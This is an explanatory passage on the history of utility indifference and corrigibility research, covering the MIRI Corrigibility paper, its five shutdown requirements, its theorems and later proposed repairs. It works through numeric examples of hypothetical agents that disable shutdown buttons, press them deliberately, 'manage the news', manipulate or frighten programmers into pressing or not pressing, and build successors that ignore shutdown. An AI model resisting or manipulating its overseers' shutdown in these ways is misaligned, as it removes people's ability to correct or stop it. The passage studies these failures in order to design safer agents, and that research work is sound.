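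Now suppose the timber is good, and the robot could spend the morning making a tool that would let it build 12 chairs in the afternoon. It knows that the signal will almost certainly get through at noon. But before noon it maximises E(u | u→u), the number of chairs it would build if the signal failed, and 12 is more than the 10 it would build without the tool. So it makes the tool, as would a robot convinced that the signal would fail. At noon it switches to tables, and it ends the day with four tables and no chairs. If it had spent the morning building chairs, it would have had five chairs as well.

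Armstrong had proved that the agent would behave this way, as part of showing that it does not plan around the change. He acknowledged that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and called this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", though perhaps an undesirable one. The robot would burn all the timber meant for tables if that let it finish one more chair leg. Anyone who knew when the signal was due could exploit this, for example by buying the table timber for almost nothing just before noon and selling it back at a high price just after.

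The robot also has no reason to look after the receiver, and might dismantle it for parts. Armstrong accepted that an indifferent agent might not preserve the machinery that updates its values, or might build other agents without it. He thought a small change to the method might solve these problems, but that in the meantime the method needed to be combined with more active safeguards.

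## 2014 to 2015: The corrigibility paper and its five requirements

In October 2014, MIRI released *Corrigibility*, in which Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong applied indifference to a shutdown button. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, presented corrigibility as a new problem area in "Friendly AI", MIRI's name at the time for the study of how to make advanced AI safe. The word came from Robert Miles, who had suggested "corrigible reasoning" that May, using "corrigible" in its dictionary sense of capable of correction. The Austin workshop that accepted Armstrong's paper on learning values also accepted *Corrigibility*.

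Soares and colleagues expected a corrigible agent to do more than tolerate correction. It should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent should tend to repair it, or at least tell the programmers. It should also preserve their ability to correct it while it rewrites itself or builds new systems. The researchers thought that failure to produce corrigible agents was reason enough to abandon a project.

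"Corrigibility" considers making the agent uncertain about its own utility function, so that it would learn the right one from people, but rejects the idea with a deliberately crude example. The programmers tell an agent to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction, expecting to correct it by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The agent would study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It would resist because it is uncertain about what satisfies people, but not about the mistaken instruction to maximise satisfaction.

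The authors chose shutdown because it was a small, formal problem that still contained these difficulties, and they did not expect anyone to fit real agents with buttons of this design. Yudkowsky and Soares later had some regrets about the choice. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they wrote that the real question was how an agent could let one more yes-or-no answer from people change its preferences, without removing the mechanism that receives the answer or manipulating people into giving whichever answer is easier to satisfy. They wished they had called it something like the "preference-learning problem".

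### The three-step model

The paper's model of shutdown has three steps:

1. The agent takes a first action, a₁.
2. The programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, o, which shows what they did.
3. The agent takes a final action, a₂.

The observation can also include other information, such as the result of a coin toss. For each first action a₁, the agent assigns each observation o a probability, written p(o; a₁). The probability that the button is pressed can therefore depend on the agent's first action, such as hiding the button or alarming the programmers.

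The agent maximises the expected value of a utility function U(a₁, o, a₂). It works backwards, finding the best final action a₂ for every combination of first action a₁ and observation o. It then chooses the first action with the highest expected utility, given what it would do afterwards.

The programmers build U from two other functions. The normal utility function, U_N, is their first attempt to specify their own goals, and they want a shutdown button in case U_N contains mistakes. The agent should follow the shutdown utility function, U_S, once the button is pressed, and U_S ranks shutting down safely highest.

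Soares and colleagues assumed that the programmers already have a suitable shutdown utility function, U_S, but admitted that this was unrealistic. An agent that runs on one computer and has hardly affected the outside world could shut down by saving its state to disk and turning off the power. But an agent that has started constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped its heavy machinery at once. If it had to take down everything it had started, parts of the agent would need to keep running for hours or days.

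### The five requirements

Soares and colleagues wanted to combine U_N and U_S into a single function U that meets five requirements:

1. U gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to cause a press in any other way.
4. U gives the agent a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
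5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

An agent that wants to be shut down could be dangerous, because if it could not reach the shutdown button, it might deliberately cause harm so that the programmers would press it. The requirement about successors rules out an agent that shuts down on command after starting another program that does not.

Requirements 4 and 5 conflict, because any effort the agent spends on making its subagents obey is effort it does not spend on U_N. Soares and colleagues left open how much the agent should give up to ensure obedience. They pointed out that "at all costs" would be a bad answer, because the agent, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

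Later authors have judged their own proposals against this list or a shortened form of it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) restates the requirements. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, keeps the requirements about shutdown, interference and usefulness, and treats repairing the button and passing obedience on to new subagents as parts of corrigibility beyond these.

### Paying the agent to shut down

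A few lines of code that replaced U_N with U_S at a press would not be enough, because until then the agent would have a reason to delete them. Soares and colleagues instead gave the agent one function that covers both cases from the start:

- If nobody presses the button, U = U_N.
- If someone presses it, U = U_S.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* that this gives the agent a reason to build successors that also maximise U, because a successor that kept maximising U_N after the button was pressed would score badly on U.

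In the simplest version, U_S has only two values, a high one if the agent shuts down and a low one if it doesn't. The size of the high value makes no difference to an agent that maximises U_S alone, but it matters once the two functions are combined, because the agent can then compare it with what it would gain by continuing to run.

The agent in the earlier example gains 10 if it keeps running, faces a 0.3 chance of a button press, and loses 1 if it disables the button. Suppose it also loses 1 if it presses the button itself.

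| Payment for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 10.6 | 9 | 11 |

With no payment, the agent disables the button, as before. With a payment of 12, leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 = 10.6, while pressing it is worth 12 − 1 = 11, so the agent presses it. With a payment of 10, leaving the button alone is worth 10, while pressing or disabling it is worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone.

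#### Theorems 1 and 2

The paper's first two theorems show that this happens in general. Both concern actions that have lower utility under U_N than leaving the button alone. Theorem 1 shows that the agent still prefers such an action if it makes a press less likely and the utility of shutting down is low enough. Theorem 2 shows the same for an action that makes a press more likely, if the utility of shutting down is high enough.

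The example shows where the limits come from. Let G be the gain from running, c the cost of interfering, p the probability of a press if the agent leaves the button alone, and S the payment. Leaving the button alone is worth (1 − p) × G + p × S. Disabling it is worth G − c, which is more whenever

S < G − c/p

Pressing it is worth S − c, which is more whenever

S > G + c/(1 − p)

With the numbers above, the agent disables the button if the payment is below about 6.7, presses it if the payment is above about 11.4, and leaves it alone in between. (In the paper's model, the agent bears the cost only when the button stays unpressed, which would lower the upper limit to 10.) Without a payment, the first inequality becomes p × G > c, the condition under which an ordinary agent disables its off switch.

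The less utility the agent loses by interfering, the more precise the compensation must be. If the agent lost only 0.1 instead of 1 by disabling or pressing the button, the compensation would have to lie between about 9.7 and 10.1. Only compensation equal to G works however small the loss. Soares and colleagues therefore set the compensation to the highest value of U_N that the agent could reach with the button unpressed, and noted that nearby values would work if manipulation greatly reduced the agent's utility.

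Both theorems assume an agent that maximises expected utility, so they don't show whether other kinds of agent would have the same problem. Thornley later proved theorems that cover a wider class of agents. He also set out conditions under which an agent with a reason to interfere will do so.

#### Why a fixed payment does not stay right

The utility an agent must get for shutting down to make it indifferent depends on how much utility it expects if it keeps running, which its programmers may not know when they build it. Even if they guess correctly, the amount changes as the agent works. Soares and colleagues gave the example of an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. It can now get much more utility under U_N by continuing to run than by shutting down, so it has a reason to prevent a shutdown.

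Suppose the programmers have fixed the value of shutting down at 10 and a win raises the value of running from 10 to 20. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17, and disabling it is worth 19. If a setback instead lowers the value of running to 5, leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5, and pressing it is worth 9. Because the value of shutting down stays fixed while the value of running changes, the agent disables the button after the win and presses it after the setback.

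A single compensation term is also too crude for an agent that can build other agents. When the shutdown button is pressed, the programmers care about more than whether the original machine halts, because it may have built a successor that nobody can shut down. U_S then has to depend on the agent's first action as well as its last, so the value of U_S after a press is not a single known number.

### The compensation term

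To keep the agent indifferent as its prospects change, Soares and colleagues replaced the fixed payment with a compensation term, f, whose value depends on the agent's first action:

- If nobody presses the button, U = U_N.
- If someone presses it, U = U_S + f(a₁).

The term is

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

Both parts are conditional expectations over cases in which the agent takes action a₁. The first is the average of U_N when nobody presses the button. Adding it as a bonus removes the agent's reason to prevent a press. The second is the average of U_S when someone presses the button. Subtracting it removes the agent's reason to cause a press.

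In the example, suppose that U_S assigns 1 to a clean halt and 0 to carrying on. A press and no press must both have nonzero probability, or one of the averages in the formula is undefined. So suppose that disabling the button leaves a 0.01 chance of a press, and that the agent's attempt to press it succeeds with probability 0.99.

| First action | Chance of a press | U_N if not pressed | f | U after a press and a halt | Expected U |
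|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.3 | 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 10 |
| Disable it | 0.01 | 9 | 9 − 1 = 8 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 9 |
| Press it | 0.99 | 9 | 9 − 1 = 8 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 9 |

Leaving the button alone is best, and it remains best when the value of running changes. If running is worth 20, the three actions are worth 20, 19 and 19, and if it is worth 5, they are worth 5, 4 and 4. An agent that takes many actions and makes many observations needs a separate bonus and penalty for each partial history (everything that has happened so far).

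#### Why the definition is not circular

The definition of f appears circular. It uses the average of U_S after a press, which depends on what the agent will then do. The agent will do whatever maximises U, and after a press U includes f.

f can still be calculated because it depends only on the first action, which the agent has already taken by the time it sees the press. Since f adds the same amount to U whatever the agent does next, it doesn't affect which final action is best. After a press, the agent therefore chooses the final action that maximises U_S, which can be found without knowing f. That action determines the average of U_S after a press, which is then used to calculate f.

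### What the formula guarantees

Theorem 3 states that an agent that observes a press chooses its final action exactly as an agent that maximises U_S would. The argument against circularity also proves this. In the example, f is 9 if the agent has left the button alone. After a press, halting is then worth 1 + 9 = 10 and carrying on is worth 0 + 9 = 9, so the agent halts.

Theorem 4 states that the agent ranks its first actions by the average of U_N in the cases where nobody presses the button. The proof finds the expected value of U in each case separately. With no press, U is the same as U_N, so its expected value is E[U_N | not pressed; a₁]. After a press, it is the average of U_S plus f:

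E[U_S | pressed; a₁] + E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁] = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁]

The two values are the same, and the overall expected utility is a weighted average of them, so it does not depend on the probability of a press. The agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely, and it will not accept any loss of U_N, however small, to do so. This rules out the kinds of interference in Theorems 1 and 2, in which the agent accepts a loss to influence the button.

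Before the agent knows whether anyone will press the button, it chooses its first action exactly as a U_N maximiser would if it believed that nobody was going to press (Theorem 5). This is because the agent maximises the average of U_N over the cases without a press (Theorem 4), and a U_N maximiser with that belief would consider only those cases. If the button stays unpressed, U is the same as U_N, so the agent chooses its final action in the same way.

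The agent has accurate beliefs about the button but plans as if they were wrong. The workshop robot, for example, spent its morning on a tool it would almost certainly never use.

### The missing random event

Soares and colleagues described their formula as a variation on the technique in Armstrong's forthcoming workshop paper. The bonus and the penalty match the two amounts in his formula for changing an agent's goal, but Soares and colleagues left out the random event that Armstrong had placed between the signal and its effect.

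In Armstrong's 2010 report, that event was ideally a quantum measurement, which the agent could not influence, and the agent was indifferent only to its result. In the new formula, the agent is indifferent to the button press itself. The programmers may decide whether to press in response to what the agent has done, and the model expressly lets the agent's first action change the probability of a press. In the terms that Armstrong and O'Rourke later introduced in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), the press is riggable, meaning that its probability depends on the agent's policy, and the measurement is unriggable.

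The new design is simpler to use because a press always takes effect, whereas Armstrong's device has to fail occasionally. The drawback is that the compensation now comes from an average over cases that differ by more than chance. Days when nobody presses the button are better than most, just as days when nobody carries an umbrella have better weather than most.

Suppose the agent's day is equally likely to go well, which is worth 10 under U_N, or badly, which is worth 4. The programmers press the button on 1 good day in 10 and on half of the bad days. The average day is worth 7, but the average day without a press is worth (0.45 × 10 + 0.25 × 4) / 0.7, or about 7.9. If the agent learns how the day is going at the same moment as the press, the formula compensates it with 7.9 even on a bad day. Armstrong's construction would credit the agent with only 4, because it compares a bad day on which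 the signal got through with an equally bad day on which it failed. An agent that can influence the timing of a press can gain from this difference.

### Which requirements the formula meets

The formula fully meets the first requirement, since by Theorem 3 the agent shuts down after the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues thought it also met the requirement to maximise U_N otherwise, for a suitable reading of "otherwise", but in an undesirable way, because the agent maximises U_N as if it were certain that the button would not be pressed.

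"Corrigibility" warns that the formula does not meet the two requirements about interference, although Theorem 4 seems to show that it does. The theorem measures losses by the average of U_N over the cases without a press. An agent can raise that average by "managing the news", which means causing presses when U_N would be low and preventing them when it would be high.

The formula fails the requirement about successors entirely, because the agent will not accept any loss of U_N to ensure that what it builds obeys a shutdown command. Soares and colleagues suspected that no simple combination of U_N and U_S could meet all five requirements, and that a solution might mean giving up utility maximisation, though they did not know what could replace it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reports a more general result, that no single reward function can satisfy all five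 across a class of problems in which, among other things, the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its own reward.

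## 2014 to 2016: Two failures and the attempts to repair them

An agent that maximises U, the combination of U_N and U_S with the compensation term f, will not give up any U_N to keep its ability to shut down. Soares and colleagues proved this as Theorem 6 of the corrigibility paper and illustrated it with an agent that is about to write the software for all the heavy machinery on a building site. The agent can write software that safely halts the machines when someone presses the shutdown button, or software that ignores the button.

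Suppose the obedient software takes slightly longer to write, so the project is worth 9.99 under U_N instead of 10. U_S assigns 1 if everything halts safely and −1,000 if the machines keep running.

| Software | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | f | U after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 9.99 | 1 | 8.99 | 9.99 |
| Ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button, because that option scores 10 rather than 9.99 whether or not anyone presses it. The machines would do great harm after a press, which lowers the average of U_S by 1,001, but f subtracts that average and so rises by 1,001, leaving only the 0.01 difference in U_N.

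In the theorem, v_N is the average of U_N over the cases without a press, and v_S is the average of U_S over the cases with one. If action a beats action b by ε on v_N and loses to it by δ on v_S, the agent prefers a, however small ε is and however large δ is, since the agent ranks its first actions by v_N alone (Theorem 4).

In his entry on utility indifference for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, Yudkowsky blamed the minus sign in the compensation and offered the rule of thumb "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." Leaving future changes in the compensation out of the utility function does not help, because the agent would then disapprove of its own later versions, which would use a different amount of compensation.

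Soares and colleagues thought this failure was harder to fix than the other one they found, because it follows from their requirement that the agent act exactly like a U_N maximiser until someone presses the button. A U_N maximiser would take the extra 0.01.

The problem extends beyond the software and successors the agent builds. An early reader of the paper imagined programmers who press the button with a remote-controlled robot arm. An agent that makes paperclips might take the arm apart for its metal without aiming to resist shutdown. Soares agreed that this was the problem in Theorem 6. The reader added that the agent would be unsafe even if ε were zero, since it would then have no reason to spare the arm.

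Just after Theorem 6, the paper credits Armstrong's version of indifference with averting "this particular failure mode". His version does avert the paper's other failure, managing the news, but the claim is hard to reconcile with Theorem 6. Armstrong's 2015 formula also subtracts what the agent can expect to achieve under its new goal, and he acknowledged that his agent might build others that lacked the machinery for changing goals.

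### Managing the news

The paper's formula also gives the agent a reason to arrange presses. In Soares and colleagues' example, the agent sees the result of a coin toss at the same moment as it sees whether anyone has pressed the button. U_N is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can simply watch, or it can first build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. It compares the two by the average of U_N over the cases without a press:

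- Watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.
- Building the arm is worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10, because the button stays up only when the coin lands heads.

So the agent builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, and when it does, the arm presses the button and the agent shuts down. But the compensation term credits the agent with the 10 it would have had on heads.

The same trick works however unlikely the good outcome is. Benja Fallenstein, a co-author of the paper, described an agent that wants money, buys a lottery ticket and builds a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins the jackpot. The button then stays unpressed only if the ticket wins, so the agent values the plan as if it were certain to win. Yudkowsky called this an "infinite improbability drive", after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. A reader had tried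 a similar lottery on Armstrong's 2010 design, where it failed because the agent could not influence the quantum measurement.

The agent also has a reason to prevent some presses. If someone has built an arm that presses the button on heads, the button goes unpressed only on tails, and the agent expects 0. Removing the arm raises its expectation to 5.

These incentives become dangerous when people are the ones who press the button. The programmers don't trust U_N, and an event that ranks very high under U_N might horrify them. An agent that foresees them shutting it down in response has a reason to change the programmers so that they don't. An agent that can't reach its own button might also commit itself to doing something destructive whenever its plans go badly, so that people press the button. Since the agent acts as if the button could never be pressed, linking setbacks to presses makes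 the setbacks seem impossible. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (Raemon, 2025) reposts MIRI's later account of the problem, in which an agent terrifies its user after every setback.

The name "managing the news" comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1981 criticised evidential decision theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". That theory ranks actions by conditional expectation, so it would have a commuter leave an umbrella at home because carrying one is evidence of rain. Soares and colleagues suggested that the agent might instead reason about what would happen if someone forced the button up or down, but left the details to later work.

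### Putting the random event back

Armstrong pointed out to Fallenstein that the paper had left out the random event in his own proposal. She put it back and analysed the result. In her version, the agent changes its goal only if someone presses the button and the signal gets through, and the signal nearly always does:

- If nobody presses, or the signal fails, U = U_N.
- If someone presses and the signal gets through, U = U_S − E[U_S | pressed, signal through; a₁] + E[U_N | pressed, signal blocked; a₁].

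This removes the agent's reason to build the arm. The arm presses only on tails, so every press with a blocked signal also happens on tails, where U_N is 0. The agent therefore gets a credit of 0 after a press. The arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching.

This protection depends on the agent being unable to influence the signal. If it could tamper with the signal, it would press the button every time and block the signal only on heads. The coin would then be heads whenever the signal was blocked, so the plan would be worth 10. Fallenstein found no way to build an improbability drive when the signal fails independently of everything else, but she wasn't sure that anyone could prove it impossible.

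#### The businessperson's wager

Fallenstein then showed that her agent would still accept what look like terrible bets. Like the workshop robot, it plans as if the signal were certain to fail whenever someone presses the button. So it might offer a businessperson a deal in which it promises to make sure someone presses the button. If the signal gets through, the agent will hand over everything it owns. If the signal fails, the businessperson will hand over everything they own, which is ten times as much. In Fallenstein's example the chance of failure is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, so the businessperson accepts, and the agent loses all its money.

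To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the signal fails once in 100 times, the agent owns 100, the businessperson owns 1,000, and U_N counts the agent's money. The bet changes the agent's wealth by 0.99 × (−100) + 0.01 × 1,000 = −89 on average. But the agent has 1,100 if the signal is blocked, and the formula credits it with the same amount if the signal gets through. The agent therefore values the bet at 1,100 and declining at 100.

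Rarer failures make the bet worse for the agent's owners but don't change how much the agent values it. An agent about to shut down has no further use for money that its owners could still use.

Fallenstein also considered a version that avoids averaging over an impossible case, which can arise if some action rules out a press. This version compares the cases in which the press and the random event match with those in which they differ. The agent still plans with the wrong probabilities and offers the bet.

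#### Could a cleverer combination help?

The physicist Max Tegmark asked Fallenstein whether every way of combining U_N and U_S, including non-linear ones, would have the bad consequences described in the paper. She answered that the question is either trivial or not yet precise. If "maximise U_N until someone presses the button" means maximising the average of U_N over the cases without a press, as in the paper, then that definition and the obvious choice of final action determine what the agent does in every situation. Any utility function that produces this behaviour then has the same consequences, however complicated it is.

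If the phrase means something else, someone first has to define that meaning, and a theorem can't show which meanings are acceptable. Armstrong's random event amounts to one alternative meaning, but it leads the agent to make bad bets.

### Choosing an event that the agent cannot influence

Armstrong (2015), in *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, argued that a random event is the cleanest way to define what would have happened otherwise. As in his earlier proposals, what the designers care about depends on an event X that the AI can't manipulate, and the counterfactual is the case X = 0. Besides a chaotic process, he now suggested that X could be the result of a past process that someone had recorded but not yet revealed, or possibly a fact about the AI's own decisions that it couldn't find out.

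Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, replied that planning around extremely unlikely events can lead to strange beliefs, such as that the world is an illusion. If a device fails only once in 10¹⁰⁰ uses, an apparent failure is more likely to mean that the agent's whole picture of the world is wrong than that the device failed. An agent that plans for the failure is then planning for a world where that picture is wrong. This limits how rare the failure can safely be.

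Christiano was more worried about how people would react. An AI that acts as if the explosives will never go off must still predict what its makers would do when a button that works 99.999999% of the time fails. They would probably panic and turn off the machine some other way. He preferred to use events that were reasonably likely, and thought the problem might not arise in some uses. The drawback for a shutdown button is that it would then often fail.

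Soares objected that the proposal amounted to causal decision theory, which ranks actions only by what they cause. He had in mind Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave a second, smaller sum alone. If X = 0 means that the player need not act as predicted, a player who plans for X = 0 takes both sums. Armstrong answered that he didn't intend the method for counterfactuals about the agent's own choices. He wanted to replace the press with something harder to manipulate.

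He also had an idea that bears on Theorem 6. The button would let the agent change its own utility function, instead of changing it directly, and the agent would receive a small bonus for making the change. This would give the agent some reason to keep the button working. It would also give the agent a reason to manipulate its operators into pressing the button, but only if the manipulation used up less utility than the bonus provided.

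### Compensating for what the agent actually observed

Readers of the corrigibility paper had meanwhile been working on a repair that needed no random event. One suggested basing the compensation on the observation that the agent actually makes. Write max U_N(a₁, o) for the highest value of U_N that any final action could reach after the first action a₁ and the observation o, and max U_S(a₁, o) for the corresponding value of U_S. The proposal was:

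- If nobody presses, U = U_N.
- If someone presses, U = U_S + max U_N(a₁, o) − max U_S(a₁, o).

If the arm presses the button on tails, the agent now gets the most it could have had on tails, which is 0, so building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. This agent chooses its first action as if it would keep pursuing U_N after a press, whereas the paper's agent acts as if there would be no press.

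A reader of MIRI's later account independently arrived at much the same repair and wondered why MIRI still called the problem open. In the reader's example, Bob earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he reaches Tower Bridge in London. If Alice presses a button, he must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and his pay changes to offset the difference in travel time from where he is at that moment. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10. Bob has no reason to touch the button at any point on his walk. But, as the reader acknowledged, he also won't spend even one extra second to take a route that passes close to both places.

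Bob's refusal is Theorem 6 again, and the cause is the term that the formula still subtracts. In the building example, the agent still expects 10 from the software that ignores the button and 9.99 from the software that obeys it. Another reader of the corrigibility paper therefore dropped the subtraction and gave the agent credit for both goals in both cases:

- If nobody presses, U = U_N + max U_S(a₁, o).
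- If someone presses, U = U_S + max U_N(a₁, o).

The added term doesn't depend on the final action, so the agent still pursues U_N without a press and U_S after one. Before it knows whether there will be a press, though, it cares how well it could do at each. The obedient software is worth 9.99 + 1 = 10.99 and the other software is worth 10 − 1,000 = −990, so the agent writes the obedient software.

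The reader also gave a weighted version, in which the agent plans as if it would have to shut down with a fixed probability p, whatever it observes. As p approaches 0, this version becomes the earlier repair.

It is then hard to choose how heavily to weight U_S. The reader imagined an AI that decides it must take over the world to save it and builds an army of subagents. The AI might judge that making the subagents obey the button isn't worth the added risk of failure. Weighting U_S more heavily could prevent this, but U_S would then outweigh U_N in smaller decisions. The reader hoped to solve the problem by making U_S itself penalise large failures of obedience more than small ones.

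Neither repair stops the agent from accepting bad bets. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet in which it wins 1,000 if it keeps working after a press and pays 100 if it halts. The highest value of U_N after a press comes from continuing to work and winning the bet, so the formula credits the agent with that win. The agent accepts the bet, halts after the press and pays the 100.

### Forcing the button from outside

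Soares replied that MIRI had found something similar but had not yet written it up. He put the idea in terms of causal counterfactuals:

- If nobody presses, U = U_N + E[U_S | do(press)].
- If someone presses, U = U_S + E[U_N | do(no press)].

Each case gives the agent the utility it would expect in the other. Soares thought this seemed to meet all the requirements in the paper, but he was cautious because his group had taken a while to notice that their first formula led the agent to manage the news.

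The coin shows that his caution was justified. Let U_S be 0 throughout, and suppose that nobody presses unless the agent builds the arm. Watching is worth 5. If the agent builds the arm and the coin lands heads, it gets 10. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses, and the agent gets the value it would expect if someone had forced the button to stay up. Forcing the button does nothing to the coin, so this value averages over heads and tails and comes to 5. Building the arm is therefore worth

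0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5

and the agent builds it. The compensation for tails is too high, as it was in the paper, though by 5 instead of 10. The readers' formulas avoid this by keeping the coin as it actually landed.

For agents that act over many steps, Soares suggested a separate correction for each partial history, with the earlier observations held fixed. Under this correction, if the agent sees the coin land before the arm presses, its compensation on tails is 0 and the arm is worth only 5. But in the three-step model the agent observes the coin and the press together, so there is no earlier observation to hold fixed.

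The replies to Soares concentrated on a different weakness. Suppose the agent knows that the programmers will press the button, and someone offers it 2 if they don't, in return for 1 now. The agent would lose 1 by accepting. But the formula values U_N as if someone had forced the button to stay up, which makes the deal worth −1 + 2 = 1, so the agent accepts.

Soares conceded the point, with a qualification. The designers could separate the physical press from the variable that tells the agent whether a press has occurred, and force only the variable. The agent would then refuse if the payment depends on what the programmers physically do, because it expects them to press anyway, but it would still accept if the payment depends on the variable. Soares considered making the agent act as if nobody else could observe the variable, but thought this would be very hard to set up and "horribly hacky".

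### Fixed weights and stable actions

A related approach makes the agent weigh its two goals in a fixed proportion, whatever the real chance of a press. In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky gave the example of an agent that maximises

0.75 × E[U_N | not pressed; a] + 0.25 × E[U_S | pressed; a]

This agent has no reason to cause a press just because U_S offers more than U_N. But the formula still uses conditional expectations, so the agent can manage the news, for example by arranging for the button to be pressed when it would otherwise expect a low U_N.

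Yudkowsky illustrated this with an asteroid that has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. Suppose U_N is 100 if it misses and 0 if it hits, and U_S is the same either way. If the agent leaves the button alone, the first term is 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. If it commits to pressing the button exactly when the asteroid hits, the asteroid misses whenever the button isn't pressed, and the first term rises to 75. The agent acts as if its commitment had cut the chance of an impact from 99% to 25%.

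Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered replacing the fixed weight with one that matches the actual probability of a press. They looked for an action and a probability q such that the action is best for an agent that treats the chance of a press as fixed at q, and taking it leads to a press with probability q.

In a simple version with conditional expectations, the search can cycle between two plans. Suppose that an impact lowers both U_N and U_S by 100. With q at 0.1, the agent presses exactly when the asteroid hits, for an apparent loss of 10. That makes a press 99% likely, and with q at 0.99 the agent does better to press exactly when the asteroid misses, for an apparent loss of 1. The chance of a press then falls to 1%, and with q at 0.01 the agent returns to its first plan.

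Olah and Taylor's actual proposal used causal counterfactuals in both terms, so the agent would have no incentive to link the button to the asteroid. Yudkowsky suspected that the agent would still misbehave, because it would assign zero or near-zero probability to the real world, in which the button is connected to other events.

### Taylor's three-sided die

Taylor showed how to get the effect of a causal counterfactual from a rare random event. Before the programmers act, a hidden mechanism rolls a three-sided die. With a tiny probability ε, the result is *a*, and the mechanism stops the button from going down, however hard anyone pushes. With the same probability the result is *b*, and the mechanism pushes the button down itself. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent sees whether the button goes down but never sees the die. Its utility is

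- q × U_N if the result is *a*,
- (1 − q) × U_S if the result is *b*,
- 0 otherwise,

where q is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Setting q very close to 1 gives a variant of utility indifference. Taylor first set it to one half.

In the coin example, this objective gives the right answer. Only cases with result *a* count towards U_N, and in those the arm can't move the button. The coin lands heads half the time, so the average of U_N is 5 with or without the arm. The scaling by q and ε is the same for both plans, so it doesn't affect the choice.

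The objective also addresses the problem in Theorem 6. Because result *b* makes U_S count even if no one ever presses the button, the agent in the building example, with q at one half, compares 9.99 + 1 with 10 − 1,000 and writes the obedient software. Taylor expected the agent to gather resources and put off important decisions until it had seen whether the button was pressed, since it would then know which goal to pursue.

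#### Bad bets

Taylor's first objection was that the agent ignores cases that make up nearly all the probability. In the remaining cases, the die alone determines whether the button goes down, so the agent acts as if what people intend and how hard they push had no effect on the button.

Suppose the programmers are about to push the button, and someone offers the agent a bet in which it wins 10 if the button stays up and loses 100 if the button goes down. U_N counts only in result *a*, where the button stays up and the agent wins 10. If U_S doesn't count money, the possible loss of 100 doesn't affect the agent's choice, so it takes the bet and almost certainly loses 100.

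#### People who use something other than the button

Her second objection, which she credited to Yudkowsky, was that if the button sticks, the programmers might try to stop the AI some other way, such as with bombs. The first half of the agent's utility comes entirely from cases in which the button can't go down, including some in which the programmers have tried to push it. The agent therefore gains by making sure beforehand that they won't use the bombs, perhaps by manipulating them psychologically.

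Suppose, as in the example of an ordinary agent with an off switch, that running is worth 10 and the programmers will push the button with probability 0.3. If the button doesn't work, they will bomb the agent. The agent can dissuade them from bombing it, which reduces the value of running by 1 and doesn't affect U_S. In the cases with result *a*, doing nothing is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and dissuading them is worth 10 − 1 = 9, the same values that led the ordinary agent to disable its off switch. The die removes the agent's incentive to interfere with the button, but not its incentive to interfere with every other means of stopping it.

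The makers could promise not to use bombs if the button failed, but Taylor thought this brittle and unrealistic. The promise would also mean giving up the other safeguards in exactly the cases where the button had failed. Christiano's remark about people who panic when a reliable button fails reflects the same worry.

Taylor traced both objections to the weight that the agent gives to rare cases. She would have preferred a form of indifference that used no causal counterfactual, real or simulated, but she was unsure whether one existed. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* later showed that no agent can satisfy two conditions both robustly and coherently. The first, called sane pure bets, limits the agent's preferences between actions that make an event such as shutdown equally likely. The second is a weak form of indifference to the event, which seems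 necessary but is not sufficient for robust indifference. The result suggests that the bad bets did not come only from the particular formulas that people had tried.

### An objection to the whole approach

A commenter on the Arbital entry doubted that indifference was the right thing to repair. The commenter wrote that people usually studied corrigibility because they had an intuition that it should follow from a kind of intellectual humility, which nobody yet knew how to model. Even if indifference worked well, it would address only some symptoms of lacking that humility. The commenter added that presenting indifference as one of the few concrete approaches might put off mainstream AI researchers, who would be more open to the idea of humility.

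The commenter saw two more natural ways to build an AI that lets people switch its goals. The AI could have a principled treatment of its uncertainty about what it ought to value, or it could take on its users' preferences about when it should shut down or modify itself. The commenter thought both would probably work if researchers could solve the rest of the problem of controlling AI. Soares and colleagues' example of the agent that drugs people does not rule out the first approach, because an agent could also be uncertain about the instruction itself.

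## 2016 to 2017: Interruptible learning agents

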